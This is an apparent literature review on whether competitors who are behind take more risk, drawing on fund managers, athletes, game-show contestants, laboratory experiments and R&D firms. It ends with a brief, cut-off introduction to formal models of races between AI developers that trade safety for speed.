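In *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2011) examined how investors' returns change when a fund changes its risk. According to Karoui and Meier, the paper's conclusion is that increasing risk is likely to destroy value. We would expect this if managers accept a worse average result in exchange for a wider spread of outcomes. But unskilled managers may be more likely both to change their risk and to earn poor returns, in which case the added risk may not have caused the loss.

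Swedroe's *Underperformance Can Mean More Risk* summarizes research on active share, the part of a fund's portfolio that differs from its benchmark index. Funds that were behind increased their active share most when they were still within reach of the winners, as Liu's model of a race would suggest. The change made them more likely to move up the ranking but didn't improve their final rank on average, because the few that failed fell a long way. For example, a gamble with a three in four chance of gaining 5 places and a one in four chance of losing 15 usually succeeds, but its average gain is zero.

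British funds that were behind at midyear appeared to do better. Jans and Otten found that these funds narrowed the gap in risk-adjusted performance in years when they increased their risk more than the leaders did. Some of that recovery would have happened anyway, because funds at the bottom of a ranking have usually had bad luck as well as bad judgement.

Recent work suggests that volatile funds attract money whether or not they are behind. *Mutual Fund Strategy* (Chalmers and Dayani, 2026) compares US share funds that held many extreme winners and losers with funds that sought moderate, consistent gains, using data from 1993 to 2020. The funds with extreme holdings had a monthly volatility of 3.5%, compared with 2.4% for funds that avoided them, but no better risk-adjusted returns. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of extreme holdings brought an average-sized fund about $8.4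 million more in new money each quarter. Younger funds used this strategy more, perhaps because they needed to be noticed. Funds tended to keep the same strategy over time, so much of the difference in risk between managers may be a lasting commercial choice rather than a response to a bad first half.

### Laggards gambling or leaders locking in?

The three large recent data sets use different measures of volatility, but we can convert their estimates to annual percentage points. In the last column, a positive number means laggards' volatility rose more, or fell less, than leaders'. For the first row, we assume that each step up the ranking has the same effect.

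| Study | Funds | Average annual volatility | Change for the bottom fifth minus change for the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karoui and Meier | US share funds, 1991–2010 | 17% | +1.7 points |
| Chen and colleagues | US share funds, 1999–2022 | 20% | +0.1 points |
| Andrews and Gadgil | large hedge funds, 2013–2022 | 14% | +0.7 points |

All three differences have the predicted sign, but they are small and unstable. Karoui and Meier's estimate had the opposite sign in one of two decades, and the hedge fund estimate would almost disappear without 2022. There is little evidence that mutual fund managers respond to a poor midyear rank by taking more risk. There is better evidence that the top few per cent reduce risk, although some of that reduction is probably volatility returning to normal. The best evidence that laggards take more risk comes from hedge funds, but leading hedge funds seem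 to take more risk too.

Even the hedge-fund laggards' increase in risk would do little to help them catch up. It raises monthly volatility by a tenth, from about 4% to 4.4%. If a fund needed a result one standard deviation above its average to reach the rank it wanted, its chance would rise from 16% to 18%. The laggard in the first worked example more than tripled its chance of winning by using a method with three times the spread.

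## Do trailing athletes, game-show contestants and laboratory subjects take more risk?

A weightlifter announces the weight before trying to lift it, and a contestant on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* writes down a wager. Researchers can observe these choices directly, whereas they have to infer a fund manager's willingness to take risks from noisy returns. Researchers also know the score, the rules and the time left, so they can often work out which choice gave the best chance of winning and whether the person took too much risk or too little.

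Sports data are hard to interpret because teams that fall behind are often the weaker ones, and because being ahead or behind can also change how hard a team tries. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, distinguish two ways the first stage of a contest can affect the second. The winner of the first stage is closer to the prize, so it gains more from further effort and may try harder. The loser may take more risk because it has nothing to lose. If a team loses the first match of a two-match tie and then loses the second by a wide margin, it may have taken risks that failed, or its opponents may have played harder.

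Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach studied the two effects with a randomized natural experiment in professional sport. In such an experiment, the competition's own rules assign contestants to different conditions by chance, so the stronger teams don't all end up in the same one. Laboratory experimenters have more control because they can also choose the prizes and the gambles.

### Three-point shots

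In basketball, a shot from beyond a marked line is worth three points instead of two, but it goes in less often. Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2013), in *Incidence and Consequences of Risk-Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, measured risk-taking in the NBA's 2007–08 season by the share of shots that were three-point attempts. The working-paper version, *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, reports that teams attempted more of these shots when they were behind. It found that this was a mistake in the vast majority of cases and raised the chance of winning only for teams that were many points behind.

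A rough calculation shows why the size of the deficit matters. Suppose each team has 20 shots left and makes half of its two-pointers, for an average of 1 point a shot. Three-pointers go in 31% of the time, for an average of 0.93 points. If a team is 3 points behind, switching from two-pointers to three-pointers lowers its chance of winning from about 32% to 28%. If it is 12 points behind, switching raises its chance from 2.9% to 4.0%. In this example, three-pointers become the better choice at a deficit of about 7 points.

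Grund and colleagues treated the extra three-pointers as errors, but a strong defence may explain some of them. If the defence stops a team from scoring near the basket, that team will probably attempt more long shots and also lose more often, so its three-pointers will look like a worse choice than they were.

Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner (2016), in *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking*, compared the NBA with the women's league, the WNBA. Near the end of matches, when a successful gamble could win the game, men's teams took more risk and women's teams took less. The difference grew as time ran out. But men's teams did not take more risk when a failed gamble could eliminate them from the tournament.

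Teams that cared only about winning would not make this exception. If a three-pointer gives a team its best chance of winning an ordinary match, it also does so in an elimination match, no matter how much more is at stake. Players and coaches may worry about being blamed for a failed gamble, and the blame is probably greater when it ends the season.

### How much weight to put on the bar

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the heaviest successful attempt at each counts towards the total. Choosing a heavier weight is riskier because the lift would add more to the total but is more likely to fail.

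The table shows how much more weight athletes asked for at various ranks than when they were in first place. The estimates compare the same athlete at different stages of the same competition, so they don't simply reflect differences between strong and weak lifters.

| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight compared with first place |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 kg |
| 3 | 0.50 kg |
| 4 | 0.74 kg |
| 6 | 0.89 kg |
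| 10 | 0.77 kg |
| 13 | 0.56 kg |

Athletes took the most risk in sixth place, and from about eighteenth place down they took no more than the leader. An athlete's earlier attempts affect both the current rank and the next weight. When Genakos and Pagliero allowed for this, the peak at sixth place rose to at least 1.8 kg, about half the average increase from one attempt to the next.

The two largest steps between neighbouring ranks are from first to second and from third to fourth. Both fit the incentives, since the leader can't move up and the difference between third and fourth is a medal. Athletes also asked for about 1.2 kg more than usual when they were close to the rival above them and far ahead of the one below, and about 1.2 kg less when they were far behind the rival above and only just ahead of the one below.

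Liu's model of a race also predicts that, among trailing competitors, those fairly close behind gamble most, but in the model those further behind drop out to save money. A weightlifter in twentieth place has already paid to compete and can keep lifting. Genakos and Pagliero explain that athletes this far down the ranking take less risk because they are unlikely to catch the leaders and would gain little by moving up a place.

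It is harder to tell whether attempting the extra weight helped. Each additional kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so an extra 1.8 kg lowered it by about 2 points. The true effect is probably larger, because lifters may ask for more weight when they feel strong, which makes heavy weights look easier than they are. The estimates also don't show whether athletes who took more risk won more medals.

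At a given weight, athletes were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when they were sixth than when they were first. Genakos and Pagliero tested whether tiredness or a lack of motivation could explain this, and concluded that psychological pressure was more likely. Success rates were also lower at the most prestigious competitions and when many rivals had similar scores. Leaders who expect to lift badly under pressure have a reason to choose a lighter weight, so protecting a lead may not explain all of their caution.

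Other sports provide some support for the basic prediction. According to Genakos and Pagliero, Grund and Gürtler (2005) found that trailing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution.

### Poker players and *Jeopardy!* champions

In a poker tournament, players are out when they lose all their chips, and those who last longer win larger prizes. As with fund managers, a gamble is more attractive when a player would gain more by moving up a place than they would lose by dropping one. Lee (2004), in *Prize and Risk-Taking Strategy in Tournaments*, tested whether professionals on the televised World Poker Tour respond to such differences.

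Players adjusted their risk to the prizes, but they were more sensitive to possible losses than to possible gains. A player with this bias will refuse some gambles that are worth taking. The evidence is more about prize differences than position, but the two are connected because a player with few chips usually has little left to lose by dropping a place.

The contestants in *Jeopardy!*'s Tournament of Champions often took too much risk. In *The liability of leading*, Boyle and Shapira examined their final wagers. Before the last question, each contestant bets up to their whole score, gaining the amount they bet if they answer correctly and losing it otherwise. In the tournament's first round, the winners and the four highest-scoring non-winners advanced to the semi-finals. HuffPost reported that the data covered 55 games in 11 tournaments from 1990 to 2001. The contestants knew that a non-winner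 with $8,000 had an 80% chance of advancing and that one with $9,300 was almost certain to.

Each first round had five games of three players, and nine of the 15 players advanced. By the rule of Gaba and colleagues, contestants should generally avoid variable results when more than half of them win a prize, as they did here by advancing. Yet more than half of the leaders bet enough to guarantee a win if they answered correctly, and 56% of these bets ended in elimination. Of the leaders with at least $9,300, 43% still bet something. Boyle told HuffPost that leaders took excessive risks much more often than followers did.

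For example, in one 2001 game, Michelle had $7,800 and Ryan had $7,000. Ryan could finish with at most $14,000, and Michelle bet $6,201, which would have taken her to $14,001. Ryan bet only $1,000, enough to reach the $8,000 threshold. Both answered incorrectly, so Ryan won with $6,000 to Michelle's $1,599. If she had bet only the $200 she needed to reach $8,000, she would have won with $7,600.

Boyle and Shapira attribute the pattern to contestants' attention. Leaders concentrated on staying first, while followers' attention shifted between winning and surviving. This reverses the usual prediction that trailing competitors take more risk, although the leaders took risks to finish first when a lower place would have been enough, rather than for the sake of risk itself.

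The figures probably overstate how many leaders made a mistake. A leader with $12,000 could lose a $1,000 bet and still finish above $9,300, so betting something was not always dangerous. A leader with a low score might also have had a poor chance of qualifying without a large bet, in which case losing 56% of the time could have been the best available result. Some contestants may simply have wanted to win on television.

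### A long shot worth taking

*Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournaments with Interim Performance Feedback* (Lee 2012, not the Lee who studied poker players) begins with several odd tactics from sport, including one from the 2012 Super Bowl. The New England Patriots led the New York Giants 17–15 with 69 seconds left, but the Giants were about to score. The Patriots' coach told his defence to let them score so that his team would have time to reply. One statistical service estimated that this raised the Patriots' chance of winning from 1.9% to 4.5%. The Patriots were ahead but on course to lose, and in McNamara's model a player in that position should gamble.

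Lee tested such choices on 108 students in Taiwan, who played in pairs for 24 rounds. Each round had three games of matching pennies, and each player had an even chance of winning each game. Before each round, each player chose between two ways of scoring. The safe method gave one point for each game won, or 1.5 points a round on average. The risky method gave nine points for winning all three games and nothing otherwise, or 1.125 points a round on average. The player with more points at the end won about $13.50, and the other won nothing.

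A player who is four points behind with one round left can't win with the safe method, but the long shot wins one time in eight. Earlier in the game, the choice depends on the deficit and the rounds left. Lee calculated the equilibrium for every position and found that, after allowing for random errors, subjects' choices agreed with it about 78% of the time. The table shows the results for three kinds of position.

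| Position | Best method | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Well behind, rounds 1–8 | long shot | 38% |
| Well behind, rounds 9–16 | long shot | 43% |
| Well behind, rounds 17–24 | long shot | 69% |
| Level, slightly behind or ahead, rounds 17–24 | safe method | 91% |
| Ahead and within nine points of certain victory | long shot | 5% |

Trailing players were therefore too cautious in the first two thirds of the game. The mistake probably did them little harm, because a single early round has only a small effect on the final result. By the last third, most of them were gambling when they should.

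The last row covers leaders who could make victory certain with one large gain. Winning all three games is equally likely with either method, but it earns nine points with the long shot and only three with the safe method. A leader who needs six more points to be certain of victory can therefore get them in one round only by choosing the long shot, and almost none did. Lee suggests that subjects cared about the size of their victory as well as the money, which would make the method with the higher average more attractive.

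In a study by Dijk and colleagues, summarized by Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, students managed investments and could see their rank. Those who were behind chose assets that usually did slightly badly but occasionally did very well, while leaders chose assets with the opposite pattern. A rare large gain may be the only way to overcome a lead, while frequent small gains help to protect it.

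Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kirchler and colleagues in which finance professionals took more risk when they were paid by rank or merely shown a ranking. Students took more risk only when rank affected their pay. Laggards also tended to take more risk in an experiment by Nieken and Sliwka. That experiment and Lee's long shot are stronger evidence of variance-seeking than the two investment experiments, in which riskier choices also had higher average returns.

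### Gambling with nothing to gain

People may also take risks in contests because they believe winning requires it. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, tested this idea on 192 students in Norway with a contest in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the main version, four players each started every round with 100 units of play money and could bet any part of it. A bet had a one in five chance of paying back four times the stake, and otherwise the player lost the stake. Whoever finished a round with the most play money received 100 kroner.

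If nobody bets, each player has a 25% chance of winning, but a player who bets alone has only a 20% chance. If the other three all bet, a player who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time. So betting nothing is never worse than betting, whatever the others do and however much a player enjoys risk.

| Version of the contest | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
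|---|---|---|
| 2 players, no news about the winner | 17.8 | 63% |
| 4 players, no news about the winner | 36.7 | 28% |
| 4 players, told the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% |
| Same, but a winning bet pays ten times the stake | 52.1 | 18% |

Subjects bet more when they had more rivals and when they learned the winner's total. Learning the total could have taught them the best strategy, and they were more likely to bet nothing after seeing somebody win with exactly 100 units. But they bet more after seeing a large winning total, which showed that one gamble had succeeded without showing how many had failed. The larger payout in the last version made almost no difference, which suggests that subjects were trying to win the contest and had not confused it with collecting play money.

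No subject in this experiment started a round behind. Subjects who had won fewer earlier rounds bet more, but betting more also made subjects win fewer rounds. The experiment is therefore evidence that competition encourages needless risk, but not that falling behind does.

Embrey and colleagues gave 240 students in the Netherlands the same gamble with and without a rival. The students watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 four times a second, and they could stop it at any time within 90 seconds. The number was more likely to fall than rise, and it stopped automatically if it reached zero. In the contest, based on Seel and Strack's model, the player with the higher final number won €1.50. In the solo task, a player's chance of winning the same prize was the final number divided by 30, capped at 100%. Because the number tended to fall, the best choice there was to stop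 at once and accept a 50% chance.

| Chance that each step is upward | Did not stop at once: contest / alone | Average final number: contest / alone | Predicted in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 96% / 95% | 14.7 / 14.2 | 14.5 |
| 47% | 82% / 79% | 12.9 / 12.7 | 13.7 |
| 34% | 26% / 36% | 14.7 / 14.4 | 14.5 |

Subjects in the contest gambled, and they lost most when the odds were moderately bad, which fits the theory. When the odds are nearly even, gamblers lose little, and when the odds are terrible, few people gamble for long. But subjects did almost the same when they had no rival and nothing to gain from continuing, so the contest results support the theory less than they would seem to on their own. Some subjects probably enjoyed the gamble or disliked sitting still.

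When the odds were terrible, competition seems to have made subjects more careful, which Embrey and colleagues describe as contest incentives crowding out a liking for risk. The evidence is not strong. The share who gambled was 10 percentage points lower in the contest, but this difference could be due to chance. Subjects in this group also gambled less as they gained experience, so the estimate depends on how the analysis adjusts for learning and on which task came first. At moderately bad odds, there were signs that the contest slightly increased gambling.

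### Stopping too soon

Subjects made the opposite mistake in three experiments with a race game. On each turn, a player either "holds", which keeps the gains and passes the turn to the rival, or "rolls", which may bring further gains but risks a temporary setback. Subjects held too often compared with the equilibrium.

In a familiar dice game, a player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the results, but a 1 wipes out everything gained in that turn. With 12 points at stake, another roll adds 1.3 points on average, so a player who wants the highest average score shouldn't stop there. At 20 points, another roll gains nothing on average. But a player who is far behind near the end should keep rolling even beyond 20, because a modest gain won't be enough to catch up.

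Subjects in the experiments were much less overcautious when they had to decide in advance how long to keep rolling. They seem to have understood the value of the gamble better before they had any gains to lose.

### Where people gamble too much and too little

We can judge whether competitors took the right amount of risk only where researchers could calculate the best choice or estimate how taking risks affected the chance of winning. They could do neither for the weightlifters and the poker players, whose risk-taking changed in roughly the predicted direction but may still have been too high or too low.

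| Compared with the best choice | Who | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly close | students well behind (Lee) | the game is nearly over and the safe method will probably lose |
| Too much risk | NBA teams (*Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*) | the deficit is small enough to recover with ordinary shots |
| Too much risk | some *Jeopardy!* leaders (Boyle and Shapira) | a lower place would be enough |
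| Too much risk | students offered a bad bet (Eriksen and Kvaløy; Embrey and colleagues) | the best choice is to do nothing |
| Too little risk | students well behind (Lee) | many rounds remain |
| Too little risk | students ahead (Lee) | one large gain would settle the contest |
| Too little risk | players in the race game | rolling endangers gains already made |

Trailing competitors came closest to the best choice when the deficit was obvious and little time was left. At that point, they only had to notice that the safe method would fail. When the deficit is smaller or more time is left, few people can calculate how much risk to take during a game.

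People often gambled too much when the safe choice meant doing nothing or giving up first place. They were more often too cautious when they had something to lose from the gamble or thought they could still catch up without it. These explanations are tentative because they come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. A direct test would give the same subjects the same odds and change only one feature, such as whether the stake was money they had just earned.

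Most of the laboratory subjects were students playing for small prizes, but experience and large rewards don't remove the errors. NBA teams play dozens of games a season and still seem to turn to three-pointers too early.

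## Do firms that are behind choose riskier research?

A company's accounts usually show how much it spent on research, but not how likely each project was to fail. Economists have therefore more often measured how much trailing firms spend on research than how risky that research is.

A firm can make its research riskier without spending more, so a researcher who has only spending figures can miss the change. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year testing ten variations on a known drug, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming a product. The laboratory gets one product a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95. If it doubles its budget and tests twenty variations, the average rises to two products and the standard deviation to only 1.3. If it instead spends the original $10 million on one unfamiliar compound, with a 10% chance of being worth as much as ten ordinary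 products, the average is still equivalent to one product, but the standard deviation more than triples, to 3.

### Spending at ten drug companies

Textbooks often use drug companies as their example of a patent race. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether the companies behave like racers, using more than 17 years of internal records from ten large firms. Five of the firms were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records show spending on individual research programmes, such as the search for ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. Cockburn later described the study in a chapter of *Risk and Return* (Sussex, 1999).

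Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that firms were racing, which should make each firm spend more when its rivals do. A firm's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on its spending the year before. Spending was only weakly correlated across firms, and that correlation disappeared when the researchers allowed for scientific discoveries that affected every firm.

Cockburn and Henderson found that a firm whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, measured in important patents per dollar. This is the opposite of what would be expected in a race for a limited number of discoveries, where one firm's success would leave less for the others to find. They interpret the result as evidence that firms learn from each other's research.

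These results are evidence against a simple race in which all firms speed up together, but they tell us little about firms that are behind. Cockburn pointed out that a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equally good rival may give up, and that this could also explain why rivals' spending is so weakly correlated. A trailing firm could also change its method without changing its budget, as the firms in Cabral's model do.

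The study suggests some reasons why a drug company that is behind might not gamble. Being second can still be profitable. Squibb patented the first successful ACE inhibitor in 1977, and by the late 1990s there were at least 12 oral ones. Cockburn describes drug research as a contest with many prizes, and the models predict less risk-taking when there are more prizes. A firm that learns from its rivals' discoveries also has a reason to keep working on the same problem. And drug companies rarely open or close research programmes, so they can't respond to a bad year as quickly as a fund manager can.

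Research in other industries may be closer to the races described in textbooks. A study in the Innovation Growth Lab's database found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology.

### Ambitious targets and new disk drives

Khanna and Iansiti (1997), in *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, came closer to measuring what firms try. They did fieldwork at every company in the world that made mainframes, the large central computers used by banks and governments, and studied the targets each company set for the stages of its research. Firms with a larger market share or more resources set more aggressive targets.

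This looks like the opposite of the prediction that laggards take more risk, since an aggressive target is presumably easier to miss. But a large firm may aim higher because it earns more from the same improvement. Suppose an improvement would add $1,000 to the profit on each computer. That is worth $10 million to a firm that sells 10,000 computers and $1 million to one that sells 1,000. If an attempt costs $2 million and works half the time, only the larger firm should make it, regardless of either firm's attitude to risk. Market share is also an imperfect measure of position in a race, because a firm with many customers can be behind in technology.

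Research on hard disk drives has a better measure of a firm's position, the amount of data its drives fit on a given area of disk. The economist Josh Lerner found that firms just behind the leader were the most likely to innovate next. Later researchers found the same, and also that laggards left the industry more slowly than winner-take-all models predict.

The timing of product releases may explain part of this pattern. If two firms each release a better drive every two years, one in even years and the other in odd years, the firm with the latest release always leads. The next drive therefore always comes from the firm that is behind, even though neither firm is responding to its position. Even if laggards do try harder, they could innovate often by spending more or engineering better, with no change in the spread of their results.

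Laggards may also innovate because they have less to lose. A new product takes sales from a firm's existing products, which economists call cannibalization, and a newcomer has none. Igami (2013) studied disk-drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 and found that established firms innovated later than newcomers, even though they could innovate more cheaply and had a strong motive to innovate first. Igami estimated that cannibalization explained at least 51% of the delay.

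Cannibalization, in which a new product replaces sales of a firm's existing one, can make a newcomer seem more drawn to risk than an established firm. Suppose a new drive costs $20 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working, in which case it would earn $100 million. A newcomer can expect to earn $30 million on average, which is more than the cost. An established firm whose old drive earns $60 million, all of which the new one would replace, gains only $40 million from success. Its average gain is $12 million, which doesn't cover the cost. Only the newcomer takes on the project, even though it will probably fail. The newcomer isn't seeking variance, because the project makes money for it on average.

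### Effort in laboratory races

An experimenter can randomly assign who starts ahead and who starts behind, so that leaders and followers don't differ systematically in skill or existing products. But most laboratory races let subjects choose only how much to invest, not how risky their research is.

In the laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's model, *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo also found that competitors who were level invested more as they approached the finish. This fits the model, but subjects in general invested more as they progressed, so they may not have been responding to their rivals.

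Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 two-player races among 94 people in Montreal. In each round, each player chose zero, one or two points of effort, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both invested, each gained an extra point, as if they had learned from each other's work. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, and players who tied split it.

In equilibrium, tied players choose maximum effort. A player who is two or more points behind drops out, and the leader then continues at low effort. Subjects roughly followed this pattern. On a scale from zero to two, average effort was about 1.7 for tied players, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

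Followers who were only slightly behind kept trying, however. The table shows how often players chose each level of effort.

| Position | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

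Players who were five or more points behind gave up about 94% of the time. They competed when slightly behind and quit when far behind, which resembles the behaviour in Liu's model, except that these players were choosing how much effort to make rather than how much risk to take. Progress in this experiment depended only on the players' choices, so nobody could choose a method with more variable results. A follower who chose high effort was betting on the leader's behaviour, because the gap would close only if the leader eased off.

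Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), in which stronger competition led evenly matched firms to invest more in research and laggards to invest less. If real firms behave similarly, a laggard's research budget may shrink just when the models predict it will gamble. A study that measures risk by research spending would then classify the laggard as cautious, even if it had put its whole remaining budget into one project that was unlikely to succeed.

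### What a low rank tells people about their method

Clochard, Hollard and Wirtz (2019), in *More effort or better technologies?*, asked whether people who learn their rank work harder or change how they work. They use "technology" to mean any way of turning effort into results, such as a student taking notes on a computer or studying with friends.

In the model, everyone works equally hard and chooses only which technologies to use. Each new technology changes a person's output by a random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. After trying it for one period, the person can keep it or drop it, and can also try another. A person wins a prize if their total output, minus any luck that affected everyone, reaches a threshold.

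Suppose there are two periods and the threshold for winning is 2. Someone whose first technology adds 0.5 will total only 1 by using it twice and is certain to lose, but adding a new technology in the second period gives them a 16% chance of winning. Someone whose first technology adds 1.5 will reach 3 by keeping it and is certain to win, so trying something new would lower their chance from 100% to 84%. Competitors therefore experiment only when their current technology would leave them short of the threshold.

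This is variance-seeking in the strict sense, because trying a new technology in the last period doesn't raise average output. That would change if there were a third period, because a person could drop a bad technology after one trial and reuse a good one. Average output would rise by about 0.4, so even someone with no rivals should experiment.

Without feedback about rank, people can't tell whether a poor result came from their method or from bad luck that everyone shared. A student with a low mark may have studied badly or taken a hard test. Learning that most classmates did better suggests that the student studied badly.

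Clochard and colleagues tested the model in 2011 on 174 fourteen-year-old girls at two schools in Iran. The students took four mathematics tests a week apart, and the two best in each class won a prize worth about €50. One school gave students only their marks, while the other also told each student her rank privately. Between the first and last tests, the average mark rose by about 8 points out of 160 at the school that gave only marks and by about 18.5 at the school that also gave ranks.

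The benefit of learning their rank seemed to grow with each test, and it was similar for strong and weak students. Marks also rose among students who could no longer win a prize even with a perfect final score, so competition for the prize can't fully explain the improvement. Clochard, Hollard and Wirtz (2022) later reported two field experiments and again concluded that feedback improves results even at the bottom of the ranking.

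Clochard and colleagues infer that the students found better ways of studying, but they didn't observe how anyone studied. Students may have worked harder because they disliked a low rank. Each group had only one school, so a better teacher or a livelier class could also have caused some of the difference, although pilot tests had shown the schools to be similar.

The whole distribution of marks moved upwards, which looks more like the result of learning than of gambling. If low-ranked students had switched to riskier methods for the sake of the risk, some would have done much better and others much worse.

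A research firm that falls behind also learns that its method may be worse than its rival's. It may therefore switch methods because it expects a better average result, which an observer could easily mistake for a gamble. The method it switches to may help to distinguish the two motives. A firm that has lost confidence in its own method has a reason to copy the leader, while a firm that needs luck to overtake the leader has a reason to avoid the leader's method.

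### Companies that miss their targets or fear failure

Management researchers study how companies respond to poor financial results, whether or not the companies are racing for a prize.

Bowman (1980), in *A Risk/Return Paradox for Strategic Management*, found that within most industries, companies with lower average profits had more variable profits. Investors usually expect the opposite, since they demand a higher return for taking more risk. Bowman later suggested that troubled companies take more risk.

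But a single accident can produce the same pattern. A company that earns 10% a year for four years and loses 20% in the fifth has an average return of 4% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A rival that earns 10% every year has a higher average and no variation. The first company looks less profitable and riskier, even if both made the same decisions and its loss came from a fire.

*Why Are Firms with Lower Performance More Volatile and Unpredictable?* offers another explanation, based on data from 2,681 US firms from 1980 to 2010. Bad economic shocks, including the 2008 financial crisis, hurt the weaker firms in an industry more, so those firms' profits would be more volatile even if every firm had the same attitude to risk.

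In a different theory, managers compare the company's results with an aspiration level, the result they regard as satisfactory. They may base this level on the company's past results or on those of its rivals. If results fall below it, managers look for solutions and accept more risk, whereas they see less reason to change if results are above it.

*A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003) tested the theory on shipbuilders. High-performing firms spent less on research relative to their size and launched fewer innovations, while firms with spare resources spent more on research. Launches are the more interesting measure of risk, because a company that already has an innovation must decide whether to risk launching it.

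Researchers disagree about what Greve's results imply for companies below their aspiration level. Gentry (2012), in *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage*, lists the study among several that found such firms increase their research intensity. Greve, in later work with Audia, cites it as an example of a study that found no effect on risk-taking below the aspiration level. The safer conclusion is that successful shipbuilders did less research, which resembles the evidence that leading mutual funds cut their risk.

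Research intensity can also be misleading. It usually means research spending divided by sales, so it can rise simply because sales fall. A company that spends $5 million on research and has $100 million in sales has an intensity of 5%. If its sales drop to $80 million and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 6.25%.

Staw and colleagues (1981) proposed that poor results make organisations rigid because managers who feel threatened become anxious, consider less information and fall back on familiar choices. *Toward a model of risk in declining organizations* (Wiseman and Bromiley, 1996) describes a disagreement between two groups of scholars. Scholars of decline argue that struggling companies decline further because they give up risky activities such as innovation. Scholars of risk argue that struggling companies take more risks, which lower their later performance.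 Both groups predict further decline, so a company's later losses don't show which is right.

March and Shapira (1987, 1992) tried to reconcile the two views. They argued that managers shift their attention between the aspiration level and the survival point, below which the company fails. Managers take risks when they focus on reaching the aspiration level and become cautious when they focus on survival.

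Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, used this idea to predict that large companies would take more risk after poor results and small ones would take less, because small companies are closer to failure. They studied 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, using 178 yearly records. They measured risk by the expansion of factories, including machinery, other property and the number of workers. Expansion was risky because demand for ships fluctuated widely, the equipment was hard to sell, and the companies guaranteed lifetime employment.

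In Audia and Greve's study of shipbuilders, small firms took less risk when results fell further below the aspiration level. Large firms took more risk by some measures and showed no change by others. Audia and Greve had found only six earlier studies in which results below the aspiration level affected companies' risk-taking. Four reported more risk and two, including Wiseman and Bromiley's, reported less. Both findings of less risk contradicted the researchers' predictions, so they probably didn't arise just because the researchers were looking for caution.

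Small shipbuilders were cautious, even though the start-up in the earlier calculation had more reason to gamble than an established company. That start-up had only one product, was competing for a single prize and had little else to lose, whereas a small shipbuilder can survive without beating the largest yards. Naikai, for example, had 589 employees and did much of its business in repairs, and a failed expansion could have endangered that income. Some small companies may also have wanted to expand but found that nobody would lend to them.

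These theories can predict different behaviour than the contest models do, as the table shows for companies that base their aspiration level on their own past profits.

| Company's position | Contest models | Aspiration theory | Threat and rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of rivals, but profits have fallen | less risk | more risk | less risk |
| Behind rivals, but profits have risen | more risk | less risk | no threat, so no change |
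| Behind rivals, and profits have fallen | more risk | more risk | less risk |

A company that is behind its rivals often has falling profits too, so if it takes more risk, both the contest models and aspiration theory can explain why. Leaders with falling profits and laggards with rising ones are more useful for comparing the two theories, which predict different behavior in those cases. AI companies may provide examples, since a company can trail the best system while its own revenue grows quickly.

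None of this research isolates variance-seeking. Even a company that expands a factory may do so because it reasonably expects more orders. To show variance-seeking, researchers would have to compare the average results of the projects companies chose with those of the projects they turned down.

### Weaker firms and missing firms

Even a good record of failed projects could mislead, because laggards may simply be worse at research. Suppose a leader has a 40% chance of succeeding at a project and a laggard has a 20% chance at the same project. The laggard is more likely to fail, although it hasn't chosen anything riskier. Researchers could reduce this problem by judging each type of project by how often other companies fail at it, then checking whether laggards choose the types with the widest range of results.

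Researchers could also compare the same company when it is ahead and when it is behind, as Genakos and Pagliero did with weightlifters. But a weightlifter's rank can change several times in an afternoon, while a company may hold the same position for years. When its position does change, its managers, budget and products have often changed as well.

Studies that leave out failed firms can also underestimate how many trailing firms gamble and overestimate how often gambling works. Suppose 50 of 100 trailing firms gamble, and 40% of the gambles succeed while the rest bankrupt the firm. The survivors are 20 gamblers and the 50 firms that played it safe. A researcher who studied only those 70 firms would conclude that 29% of trailing firms gamble, when 50% did, and that gambling always works.

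Audia and Greve included one shipbuilder that failed during their study and another that left the stock exchange, using the years with complete data. They couldn't get accounts for 12 unlisted shipbuilders, two of which also failed. The industry has so few companies that these missing records could considerably change how laggards appear to behave.

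## What do formal models of AI races predict for the developer that is behind?

The contest models in the earlier sections cover only what happens to the contestants. Models of AI races add a possible disaster that harms every developer, including the careful ones, and most let developers trade safety for speed. Several describe rival states rather than companies, but the mathematics is the same.

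### A laggard that can't win but still makes the race dangerous

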